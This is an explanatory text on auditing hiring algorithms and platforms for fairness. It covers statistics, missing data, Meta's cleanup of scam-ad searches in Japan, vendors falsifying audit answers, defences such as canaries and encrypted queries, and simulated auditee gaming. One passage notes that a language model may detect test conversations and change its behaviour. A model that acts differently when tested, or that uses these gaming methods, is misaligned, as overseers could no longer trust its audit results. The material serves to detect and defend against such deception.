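New York's law doesn't specify what period the data must cover, so an employer could leave out its worst months as long as it disclosed the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose allowing only data from the last 12 months and from hiring in New York. They had seen published audits whose mix of applicants made them doubt that the data came from the city.

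An auditor can use test data to answer questions that can't be answered with historical data. As in the older correspondence studies, the auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, so any difference in the tool's response must come from the name. But this measures how the tool treats equally qualified people, so it can miss unfair penalties for differences between real applicants, such as gaps in employment. The impact ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor invents. In one New York audit, Gerchick and colleagues found that the "scores" came from a random-number generator, which would tend to produce similar rates for every group regardless of what the tool did.

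### How much chance can explain

The impact ratio of 0.83 is an exact description of what happened last year. But if the employer wants to know how the tool treats applicants like these in general, the 2,000 people are a sample, and another 2,000 would have given a somewhat different ratio.

A common way to estimate the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio, because possible errors in a ratio are lopsided. The standard error, a measure of how much the result typically varies from sample to sample, is:

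√(1/250 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.073

The logarithm of 0.833 is −0.182. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.325 to −0.039. Converting these limits back to ratios gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.72 to 0.96. If an auditor repeated this procedure on many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

The interval excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between men and women. The measured ratio of 0.83 passes the 0.8 threshold, but the interval includes values well below 0.8, so the data do not show that the tool complies. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, a sample of this size would still produce a ratio of 0.83 or more about 29% of the time.

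The data are too weak to overturn a presumption of either compliance or non-compliance, so the verdict depends on which side has the burden of proof. At the same selection rates, the lower end of the interval would reach 0.8 only with about 12,300 applicants in each group.

This is why New York's requirement of a "statistically significant" audit is confusing. As Cen and Alur explain, a significance test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, a tool that complies should seldom produce a significant result, however much data the employer supplies. The same presumption gives employers a reason to supply little data. With only 100 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.53 to 1.31, and an auditor could rarely reject the presumption.

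Disparities are hardest to establish for the smallest groups. In Barcelona, non-binary candidates reached shortlists at 0.295 times the men's rate, but there were only 285 of them. Galdón-Clavell reports the ratio, the result of a significance test and the size of the group together, so readers can see both how large a disparity is and how firmly the data support it. Readers also need to know which hypothesis a test rejects. The ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs has a p-value below 0.001, which means that so large a difference would be very unlikely if men and women had equal chances, but it does not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8.

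An auditor who tests many groups should also expect false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% even if the tool treats every group alike.

### Applicants of unknown group

Suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex. New York doesn't let auditors guess it, so they leave these people out of the ratio and report how many there were. Most of the city's published audits have gaps like this.

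Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much the missing people could change the result. Let a_app be the number of applicants known to belong to group a, a_sel the number of them whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants of unknown group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool selected none of them. It is highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected every one:

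a_sel/(a_app + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a_sel + x)/(a_app + x)

For the women in the example, the lower bound is 250/1,200, or 20.8%, and the upper bound is 450/1,200, or 37.5%. Dividing by the men's rate of 30% gives ratios of about 0.69 and 1.25. The tool fails at the lower bound, but at the upper bound women are the most selected group, and the impact ratio for men is 0.30/0.375, or exactly 0.8.

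These bounds keep the men's rate at 30%, but the women's ratio could be lower if some of the 200 were men. If all 200 were men whom the tool had recommended, the men's rate would be 500/1,200, or 41.7%, and the women's ratio would fall to 0.60. However, the employer usually knows what the tool decided about each person, which narrows the possibilities. If the tool recommended 55 of the 200, about the same share as among other applicants, the women's ratio would be lowest if those 55 were men and the 145 it turned down were women. The rates would then be 355/1,055 for men and 250/1,145 for women, a ratio of 0.65.

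Gerchick and colleagues accept that such extremes are unlikely. If the tool recommended the same shares of men and women among the 200 as among everyone else, the ratio would stay at 0.83. The auditor should still report the bounds, because people who decline to state their sex may differ from those who answer. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. Collecting more applications reduces sampling error, but it doesn't narrow these bounds unless a larger share of applicants answer the question.

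### Fewer queries, and a model that may change

If the auditor has to pay for queries or the vendor limits them, choosing them well can greatly reduce how many are needed. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how few queries an auditor needs to estimate the demographic parity gap. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to get within ε of the true gap. In the example, where the gap is 5 percentage points with a 95% margin of about 3.9 points either way, halving the margin would take 4,000 applicants in each group instead of 1,000.

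An auditor who knows what type of model the vendor uses may need far fewer queries. Suppose the tool recommends everybody with at least a certain amount of experience, and the auditor knows only that this cutoff is between 0 and 40 years. The auditor can ask about an applicant with 20 years, then one with 10 or 30 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so nine queries find the cutoff to within a month. The auditor can then apply that rule to all 2,000 applications without more queries.

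Yan and Zhang also consider a vendor who changes the model after the audit but keeps its answers to the auditor's queries the same. They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it remains accurate to within ε for every model of the known type that would give those answers. The nine queries about experience come close to meeting this condition, because a vendor who keeps all nine answers can move the cutoff by less than a month, which would hardly change the gap.

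A random sample may offer no such protection. Suppose the auditor queries 500 of the 1,000 women and the tool recommends 125 of them, or 25%. If the model is flexible enough to treat each applicant independently, the vendor could later change it to reject the other 500 women without changing any of the audited answers. The women's rate would fall to 12.5% and the impact ratio to 0.42, but the published ratio would still be 0.83.

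This protection can require many more queries. Yan and Zhang show that, for a fully flexible model, a manipulation-proof estimate to within 0.25 requires querying about half the group. A small random sample would usually give an ordinary estimate that accurate, however large the group. Their more general results also show limits on how far an auditor can reduce the queries needed for an ordinary estimate. For a simple model that adds up d facts about an applicant and compares the total with a cutoff, the number of queries grows roughly with d or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, if the facts follow bell-shaped distributions. For very flexible types of model, in some cases no method does much better than random sampling. Large neural networks are probably too flexible for an auditor to count on needing far fewer queries than random sampling would.

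*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) argues that the queries needed for a manipulation-proof estimate determine nearly the whole model. A vendor who had to preserve all those answers could barely update it, even for good reasons such as a change in the job market. The paper proposes that the vendor tell the auditor which type of model it wants to use next. The auditor then looks for models of that type with the same gap as the current one, and the vendor can choose among them. This allows honest updates, but the auditor would still need to check that the vendor had installed one of those models. Keeping the gap the same would also preserve an unacceptable gap, so the vendor should fix a failing tool before using this method.

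### A report that another auditor can repeat

A second auditor should be able to start from the report, make the same choices and arrive at the same figures. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2024 proposal for auditing standards, requires evidence for New York audits that defines the tool and the dataset, explains how the employer collected demographic data, and justifies any use of test data. Brundage and colleagues want reports to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to treat it as lapsed when those conditions change. A report on the hiring tool could contain the following:

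| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor's scores and the employer's cutoff, but not recruiters' decisions |
| System | Version 4.2, cutoff of 70 points, in use throughout the period |
| Criterion | Demographic parity, with a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 that the employer set before the audit |
| Access | The employer's log of recommendations, with no access to the model's internals or the vendor's staff |
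| Data | Every application to this employer from January to December 2025 |
| Counts | Recommended: 300 of 1,000 men, 250 of 1,000 women and 55 of 200 people of unknown sex |
| Result | Impact ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Missing data | A ratio as low as 0.69 with the men's rate held fixed and no use of the known outcomes, or 0.65 in the joint worst case using them |
| Conclusion | The ratio is above 0.8, but the data do not show that the tool meets the standard for applicants in general |
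| Lapses when | The vendor retrains the model or the employer changes the cutoff |

The counts are the most useful entry for a second auditor, who can recalculate every ratio and interval from them. If the original auditor drops a small group from the analysis, the report should still give that group's counts.

Some audits involve random steps, such as drawing a sample or training a model for comparison. Reports on these audits should also say how much the result changes when the auditor runs the audit again. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare five ways of training a model and recommend one. The simulations used US census survey data on topics such as income and employment. Hiding some or all of the demographic data from the training methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the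 audit with complete data and a different random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the comparison isn't exact. But a reader who saw only the first figure would probably blame the missing data for ordinary variation.

Tomar also recommends reporting accuracy alongside any fairness gap. One method in the simulations reduced differences in error rates between groups but lowered accuracy across the whole population by 13.3 percentage points. Reporting only the gap would have made this look like an improvement.

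The auditor may have added tests that were not in the original plan. Benbouzid and colleagues encourage this when the developer's own tests have missed something, but note that it makes audits harder to compare. The report can list the added tests separately, so that next year's auditor can repeat the planned ones unchanged. The report should also state what will trigger the next audit, either a date or an event such as use of the tool in a new country.

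An auditor who repeats the work from the beginning needs the individual applications, the code and the random seeds. The applications contain personal data, so they can't go into a public report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If the oversight body can also require the employer to keep the underlying records, it can later give them to a second auditor, who would follow the same confidentiality rules as the first.

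## Checking that the auditor sees the system that users see

In 2024, scam advertisements flooded Facebook and Instagram in Japan. Some promoted fraudulent investments, and others used AI to fake celebrity endorsements. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters (2025) reviewed internal documents that describe how Meta responded.

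Anyone can search for ads by keyword in Meta's public database, the Ad Library. The company realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well it was tackling scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule that Meta had feared.

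Meta denies misleading anyone. Its staff deleted the ads from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library, and a spokesperson argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. But staff also wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators and journalists. After the clean-up, the popular searches no longer represented the ads that people in Japan saw, because scams using less famous names were more likely to remain. Every search still returned what the library contained, so this was closer to optimising for the test than to falsifying the results. The regulators could have guarded against this by varying their search terms, or by asking a random sample of users which ads they had seen.

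The company had a financial reason to prefer deletion to verification. It estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified ones could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It later compiled keyword lists for other countries. According to a document quoted by Reuters, these were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

The European Commission has since criticised how Meta assessed and reduced the risk of scam ads. Its preliminary findings, announced on 3 December in the press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), do not mention the cleaned-up searches. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

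### How few answers a vendor has to change

The Japanese regulators searched the same library as everybody else. In a declared audit of a machine-learning system, however, the vendor often knows which questions come from the auditor and can make the system answer them differently than it would in ordinary use.

Differences can also arise without intent to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. In another case, Facebook gave researchers data containing errors that undermined their published work. An auditor who finds a mismatch therefore still has to find out what caused it.

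A vendor that does want to deceive may need to change very few answers. Suppose that the auditor measures the demographic parity gap, d, and accepts any gap up to a tolerance, ε. Changing one answer moves a group's selection rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, so a change has the most effect in the smaller group. To pass, the vendor has to change at least this many answers, rounded up:

(d − ε) × n_min

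Here n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. For example, suppose an audit set has 200 men and 200 women, and the tolerance is 0.10. The hiring tool recommends 70 of the men (35%) and 48 of the women (24%), a gap of 0.11. This exceeds the tolerance by 0.01, so the vendor has to misreport 0.01 × 200 = 2 decisions. If it reports that the tool recommended 50 women instead of 48, their rate rises to 25%, the gap falls to 0.10, and the tool passes.

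| Audit set | Smaller group | Changes that hide an excess of 0.01 | Changes that hide an excess of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people, evenly split | 200 | 2 (0.5% of answers) | 10 (2.5%) |
| 400 people, one group making up 10% | 40 | 1 (0.25%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| 4,000 people, evenly split | 2,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 100 (2.5%) |

Small groups are again the hardest to protect, since one or two false answers can hide a substantial disparity. With a larger audit set, the vendor must change more answers to hide a disparity, but the share of false answers stays about the same, so an auditor who can check only a fixed number of answers gains little.

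The formula gives the minimum number of changes needed, assuming the vendor can override individual answers at will. A vendor that had to retrain its model to produce the new answers might need to change many more.

### Questions with known answers

The easiest defence is to include canaries, which are audit inputs for which the auditor already knows the system's answers from another source. Suppose the vendor sells its hiring tool online. The auditor can open an ordinary customer account, submit 50 applications and record the recommendations. Some weeks later, the auditor includes the same 50 applications in the official audit set of 400. If the vendor reports a different recommendation for one of them, the auditor has evidence that the official answers differ from those that customers get.

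Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a vendor this way. If the vendor changes m of n answers without knowing which ones are canaries, the chance that it changes a particular canary is m/n. The vendor may recognise some canaries and answer them truthfully, so let q be the probability that a canary looks like any other input. The chance of catching the vendor with one canary is then qm/n, and the chance of missing is 1 − qm/n. With k canaries, the vendor escapes only if every one of them misses. The probability of detection is therefore:

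1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

In the example, n is 400 and k is 50. If the vendor recognises none of the canaries (q = 1) and changes two answers, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If it changes 20 answers, the probability is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, but this falls to 72% if the vendor recognises half the canaries. Canaries are therefore much more likely to expose large disparities than small ones.

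The formula treats the canaries as independent draws, which slightly understates the chance of detection. Counting the combinations exactly gives a 23.5% chance of detecting two changed answers. Adding canaries raises this chance slowly. To catch two changes with 95% probability, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 questions, and would then have little need for the vendor's answers.

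The calculation also assumes that an honest vendor's tool always gives the same answer when a query is repeated. The answer may change because the vendor has updated the tool or because the tool is partly random. If honest answers differ 1% of the time, an auditor with 50 canaries has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one mismatch from an honest vendor. Before the audit, the auditor should measure how often repeated ordinary queries disagree and decide how many mismatches would justify an inquiry. Shortening the interval between the ordinary query and the official one also reduces false alarms.

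Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers either by querying the public service or by paying people to label the inputs. Querying the service shows what the system told an ordinary user, whereas labels show what the labellers think is correct. An honest system can disagree with the labels because it makes mistakes.

### Comparing the answers with outside knowledge

Sometimes the auditor can't use the system as an ordinary customer but knows many of the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies what the auditor can achieve in this case. Its idea is that a vendor who changes answers to make two groups look equal will often make the answers less accurate. The auditor therefore checks whether the gap between the groups is small and whether the answers are about as accurate as a competent honest vendor's.

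To check that the vendor is showing the same system that users see, the auditor collects inputs with correct labels, such as social media posts that clearly do or do not break a platform's rules. The auditor then sets a threshold for the share of the vendor's answers that may disagree with the labels, and treats the answers as suspicious if the share exceeds it.

The threshold has to leave room for honest mistakes, and a dishonest vendor can use that room. If a vendor's model is wrong 15% of the time and the threshold is 18%, the vendor can introduce 12 new errors in an audit set of 400 without exceeding the threshold. If the set is split evenly between two groups, those 12 changes can hide an excess gap of 0.06. The vendor can hide even more if some of the changes correct the model's mistakes. On an easier task, where the model is wrong 2% of the time and the threshold is 3%, the vendor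 can introduce only four new errors, which can hide a gap of 0.02.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found this pattern in simulated audits. They trained two types of model to predict from US census data whether people in Minnesota had a job, and compared the results for white people with those for everyone else. They also trained neural networks to recognise features such as smiles in photographs of celebrities, and compared the results for men and women. They then adapted four published methods for making models fairer and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see.

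Without the accuracy check, these changes could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often the model's entire disparity. The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained and increased the audit set from 100 to 5,000 inputs. For the smiling task, the gap a vendor could hide undetected fell towards zero. In the other three cases they plotted, a vendor could still hide part of the gap however many inputs the auditor used. Smiling is easy to recognise, so competent models have similar accuracy and the threshold can be tight. The researchers' threshold is strict enough to flag an honest vendor whose model is slightly worse than the best one. A more lenient threshold would protect that vendor but let dishonest vendors hide larger gaps.

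The auditor has to keep the labels private. A vendor that knows the labels and the threshold can look for answers that satisfy both the fairness test and the accuracy test. Such answers must exist, because otherwise no vendor could pass. A well-known public dataset is therefore a poor choice for this check, and an auditor who plans to reuse private labels next year should not tell the vendor which individual answers raised suspicion.

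The method also depends on the correct labels differing between the groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the auditor cannot detect the vendor's best strategy if there is no such gap. In that case, equalising the answers tends to move them towards the labels, so they look no less accurate than before. Detection becomes more likely as the gap in the labels grows relative to the threshold.

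This method is hard to apply to hiring because the auditor has few correct labels for rejected applicants, and because job performance is so hard to predict that even tools built in good faith make many mistakes. Content moderation seems more promising, at least for posts that nearly every informed reader would judge the same way.

### Models that can fit any set of answers

Yan and Zhang showed that well-chosen queries can limit how far the vendor of a simple model could change it after the audit without changing the audited answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues calculate how much of this protection remains for more flexible models (*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, 2024).

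If the vendor's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the questions is better than picking people at random from each group. If the auditor queries a share s₁ of one group and s₂ of the other, the gaps that a replacement model could have span a range of this width:

2 − (s₁ + s₂)

The gap between two groups' acceptance rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the range is 2 wide before the audit begins. Querying 10% of each group narrows it only to 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.1 would require querying 95% of each group. This is a worst case, because a replacement model at the far end of the range would accept nearly everyone in one group and reject nearly everyone in the other, which few employers would want.

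The researchers therefore also tested ordinary models. They tried 500 settings of four types of model, from simple linear models to large collections of decision trees, on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. On the two larger datasets, the settings that made the best predictions were also easy to audit, so an honest vendor would probably choose one without thinking about audits. But a vendor who deliberately chose the setting hardest to audit usually lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so commercial pressure to make good predictions does little to prevent that choice.

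The paper concludes that regulators need more than black-box access, or else certificates that the vendor must produce and the regulator can check cheaply.

### Asking without revealing the question

The vendor in the earlier example could hide its excess with two changes because it knew exactly which 400 answers the auditor would use. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a protocol that keeps this from the vendor. It works as follows:

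1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 applications.
2. The vendor runs its tool on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the whole table.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the applications at random, along with any canaries.
4. The auditor retrieves those answers through an encrypted exchange that does not reveal which ones they are.
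5. The auditor uses the digest to check that the answers came from the original table, then calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

The fourth step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table contains five answers, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and encrypts each number separately. With a suitable type of encryption, the vendor can multiply each encrypted number by the matching answer and add up the results without decrypting anything. The total is 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 + 0×0 = 1, which is the third answer. Only the auditor can decrypt it, and the vendor can't tell which encrypted number was the 1.

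The vendor now has to prepare for any sample the auditor might draw. The gap in a random sample is sometimes larger than the gap in the candidate set, so a vendor who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to push the gap well below the tolerance. Let δ be the risk of failure that the vendor will accept. Godinot and colleagues prove that the vendor passes with probability at least 1 − δ if the gap in the candidate set is no more than ε − γ, where:

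γ = √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)

As before, n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. If N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, at least (d − ε + γ) × N_min answers must change to reach that target.

The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to make the vendor safe, but it doesn't prove that a vendor who makes fewer changes will fail. With 200 people in each group and a 5% risk of failure, γ is about 0.21, which is more than the whole tolerance of 0.10, so the vendor can't reach the target even by removing the gap completely. Calculating the sampling error directly is more informative. The table does this for a candidate set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same selection rates as before, 35% and 24%. It assumes 50 canaries that the vendor can't recognise.

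| What the vendor does | Changed answers | Chance that the measured gap passes | Chance that a canary exposes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit: reduces the gap to 0.10 | 2 of 400 | 100% | 22% |
| Hidden audit set: changes nothing | 0 of 2,000 | About 40% | None |
| Hidden audit set: reduces the gap to 0.10 | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 22% |
| Hidden audit set: aims for a 95% chance of passing | About 80 of 2,000 | 95% | 87% |
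| Hidden audit set: removes the whole gap | 110 of 2,000 | About 98% | 94% |

The protocol makes a small deception unreliable, so the vendor must either accept a real risk of failing or attempt a much larger deception, which canaries will probably expose. Hiding the audit set does not by itself raise the share of answers that the vendor has to falsify, since ten changes in 2,000 is 0.5%, the same as two in 400. The table also shows that an honest vendor with a gap of 0.11 would pass about 40% of the time. Encryption can't fix this, because a sample of 400 is too small to distinguish 0.11 from 0.10 with much confidence.

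Godinot and colleagues also estimated the benefit of hiding the audit set on three datasets, covering credit card defaults, COMPAS scores and hate speech. They assumed that the vendor wanted to hide half of its gap and would recognise one canary in five. With 50 canaries, hiding the audit set raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for COMPAS scores by race, and from 20% to 36% for credit card defaults by gender. For hate speech by language, where the gap was less than 0.01 and the smaller group made up 8% of the candidate set, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

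These percentages were calculated from the formulas and are not detection rates measured in simulations. In every case, the theorem's target was below zero, and the researchers assumed instead that the vendor would remove its whole gap. Removing the whole gap requires changing about twice as large a share of answers as hiding half of it, which is why the chance of detection roughly doubled. A vendor willing to accept a greater risk of failing would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

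The encrypted exchange is fast. Retrieving one answer took 1.1 milliseconds from a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, so 400 retrievals would take less than half a second. From a table of 8 gibibytes, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the preparation, in which the vendor labels the candidate set and calculates the digest. Labelling 2,000 applications instead of 400 would cost little more if software did all the work, but a lot more if recruiters had to review each one.

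The main weakness is that the vendor still knows the candidate set, so it could give false answers for all 2,000 applications and treat real applicants differently. The set must also resemble real applicants, or a pass means little for them. The auditor can reduce both problems by drawing candidates from recent applications and including canaries from ordinary use. Drawing equal numbers from each group also helps, because the vendor then has to change more answers to hide the same gap.

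A stronger protocol would encrypt the applications themselves and have the vendor run its model on data it can't read. The two sides would no longer need to agree on a candidate set. But calculations on encrypted data are slow, and the vendor may have to modify the model to make them possible. A neural network would require heavy encrypted calculations for every layer, whereas looking up a stored answer takes one light calculation.

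### Proofs about the model itself

The methods so far test answers. Three others provide evidence about the model or the computer that produced them.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version commitment | The model file in front of the auditor is the same one the vendor registered earlier | Whether customers get answers from that file, and whether the model is fair |
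| Secure hardware | A particular program produced this answer on a genuine chip | Whether other customers' requests go to the same program, and whether the chip is secure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A registered model produces the stated result on a particular set of data | Whether the data resemble real users, and whether customers get answers from that model |

A version commitment is the simplest of these. The vendor gives the auditor a digest calculated from its model file. Changing even one of the model's weights would produce a different digest, and finding a second file with the same digest is practically impossible. The auditor can keep the digest without learning anything useful about the model. If a dispute arises a year later, the vendor can show the file to an inspector, who recalculates the digest. The commitment should also cover the cutoff and any filters, because a vendor can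 change its tool's decisions without changing the model file.

Secure hardware is a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner can't easily read or alter. It can produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running, and the auditor checks the signature against a key from the chip's manufacturer. The vendor can then answer the auditor's queries inside the sealed part without revealing the model. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and Godinot and colleagues note that the physical requirements limit where regulators can use this approach.

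A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A vendor could use one to prove that its secret model has a gap of 0.04 on an agreed set of applications. The auditor relies on mathematics rather than on a chip, but the vendor has to do much more computing and may have to restrict the type of model it uses. For example, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) developed proofs that decision trees were trained fairly, but decision trees are much simpler than the networks behind chatbots. In 2025 Garcia Bourrée and colleagues described cryptographic methods of this kind as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted.

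A vendor could use one model to satisfy all three methods and another to serve customers. Godinot and colleagues cite an attempt by Franzese and colleagues (2025) to address this with proofs that cover the data a system receives while in use. The auditor would still need to know that the vendor had included every customer. To help check this, the vendor could give each customer a signed receipt containing the decision and the model's digest. The auditor could then ask a random sample of customers for their receipts and compare them with the vendor's records. This would require customers to cooperate, but it would test the service they actually used.

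A model can behave differently in an audit even when it is identical to the one users see. A language model may detect signs that a conversation is a test and change its behaviour without anyone at the developer intending it, so the auditor should make test conversations resemble ordinary ones.

For a yearly audit of a hiring tool, canaries and a check of the model's digest are probably the best place to start, since they take little work and don't require changes to the model. Hiding the audit set is worth the extra effort when the vendor has a strong reason to cheat and the auditor has enough canaries to make a large deception risky. The more demanding proofs make most sense when the auditor needs to confirm a result but the vendor can't safely share its model or data.

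## Recognising gaming across a series of reports

Canaries and model digests help an auditor decide whether to trust the answers in a single audit. When the same auditee reports every six months, the auditor can also compare its reports, and a figure that looks plausible by itself may look odd beside those from other periods. But an auditee that wants to cheat can also learn from repeated audits when the auditor looks and how large an error the auditor accepts.

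Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate repeated audits to test five ways of shaping reports against five audit policies. Each run has 12 rounds, which represent six years of the half-yearly reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from the largest platforms.

The audited system has a true score between 0 and 1, such as the share of user complaints that a platform resolves correctly, and higher is better. The score usually starts at 0.5 and drifts at random, typically by about 0.02 a round. In each round the auditee reports a score and the number of cases behind it, which is either 1,000 or 100. If the auditor audits that round, they learn the true score and compare it with the report.

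### How large an error the auditor accepts

To allow for sampling error, the auditor flags a report only if it differs from the true score by more than:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the reported score and n is the number of cases. At a reported score of 0.5, the tolerance is:

- 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031 for 1,000 cases
- 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098 for 100 cases

Suppose the true score is 0.45 and the auditee reports 0.50. The auditor catches this bias of 0.05 if the report covers 1,000 cases but accepts it if the report covers 100, because the tolerance falls below 0.05 only with at least 385 cases. The auditee decides how many cases to report on, so they have some control over how strict the test is.

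The rule flags an honest report about 5% of the time, and the risk of at least one false alarm grows with each audit. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations of honest auditees, that risk was between 16.5% and 19.5% under policies with four audits. Replacing 1.96 with about 2.50 reduced it to between 4% and 6.5%. With 1,000 cases, the change raises the tolerance from 0.031 to 0.039.

### Five ways to shape a report

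An auditee can add a constant bias, which is 0.05 in every round of the simulation. A real company might do this by using the most flattering reading of an ambiguous definition every time. The bias shows up in the record as a gap of about the same size in the company's favour at every audit, whereas honest errors fall on both sides of the truth.

An auditee can also choose among definitions afresh each time. In the simulation, they calculate five estimates per round and report the highest. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 0.04 around the true score. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one estimate is less than x standard deviations above the truth. The highest of the five is below that level only if all five are, which has probability Φ(x)⁵. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.87, at x = 1.13. The average is slightly higher, at 1.163, because the highest estimate is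 occasionally very high. The expected bias is therefore:

1.163 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0465

Reporting the highest of five honest estimates inflates the result almost as much as adding 0.05 to it. The gap between the reported and true values varies, but the highest estimate is below the true value only if all five are, which happens one time in 32. An auditor should check whether the method changes from report to report, and can ask the auditee to recalculate earlier rounds under a single definition.

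In the simulation, an auditee using delay reports its score from two rounds earlier, so its reports lag behind the verified scores. Delay makes a system that is steadily getting worse look better than it is. The simulated score was as likely to rise as to fall, so delay gained the auditee almost nothing on average.

An auditee can shrink its sample to exploit the wider tolerance allowed for small samples. When the true score falls below 0.40, the auditee reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 0.05 to the score. The warning sign is a sample that shrinks when results get worse.

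An auditee who knows the audit dates can report the true score on those dates and add 0.05 to it in all other rounds. The reported score then tends to drop at each audit and recover afterwards. The true score typically moves by only 0.02 a round, so repeated drops of around 0.05 at audits would be hard to explain by chance. There could be an innocent explanation, such as audits always falling in the platform's busiest season. An auditor might notice the pattern by plotting the whole series, but Burnat and Davidson's detection rule can't pick it up because it only compares each audited report with the truth.

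### What the audit policies caught

Burnat and Davidson's five policies work as follows:

- Single audit: the auditor checks only the sixth round.
- Every third round: the auditor checks the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth rounds.
- Random dates: the auditor picks four rounds at random and publishes them in advance.
- Minimum sample: the auditor checks every third round and also fails any audited report with fewer than 500 cases.
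- Escalation: the auditor checks the fifth and ninth rounds, but checks every later round once an audit finds a gap above 0.04.

The table shows the average number of rounds before detection over 30 runs. A run without detection counts as 12 rounds. For the shrinking sample, the true score started at 0.30 so that the auditee would use the method in every round.

| What the auditee does | Single audit | Every third round | Random dates | Minimum sample | Escalation |
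|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Best of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Shrinking sample | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Honest only on audited rounds | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The first audit always exposes the constant bias, so detection time depends only on when that audit happens. Choosing the best of five estimates takes slightly longer to catch because the gap is sometimes small. With audits every third round, the stricter threshold that protects honest auditees delays detection further, from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

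The results for the last row depend on the auditee knowing the dates. Burnat and Davidson repeated the random policy with private dates and tried two auditees. One added the bias in every round, and the other guessed four dates and reported honestly on those. The auditor caught each of them in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second. Guessing was unlikely to work, because only one of the 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12 was correct.

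This is good evidence for keeping dates private, but auditors could still miss a more cautious auditee. Both of these auditees added the bias in at least eight rounds. If an auditee added it in only one, four random audits would have a one in three chance of including that round.

Burnat and Davidson also estimate how many people the inaccurate reports affect. They multiply the gap by the number of people affected, with separate totals for people inside the reported samples in unaudited rounds and people the auditee left out of the samples. With audits every third round, the constant bias gives totals of 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400 and zero, while the shrinking sample gives 39 and 534. An oversight body that looked only at the reported cases would wrongly conclude that shrinking the sample had reduced the problem by about 90%.

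### Two remedies and the failures they leave

The minimum sample size works because it stops the auditee from controlling the tolerance. At 500 cases the tolerance is 0.044, so a bias of 0.05 would exceed it. More frequent audits would not have this effect, because an auditor could check all 12 rounds and still accept a biased report on 100 cases each time.

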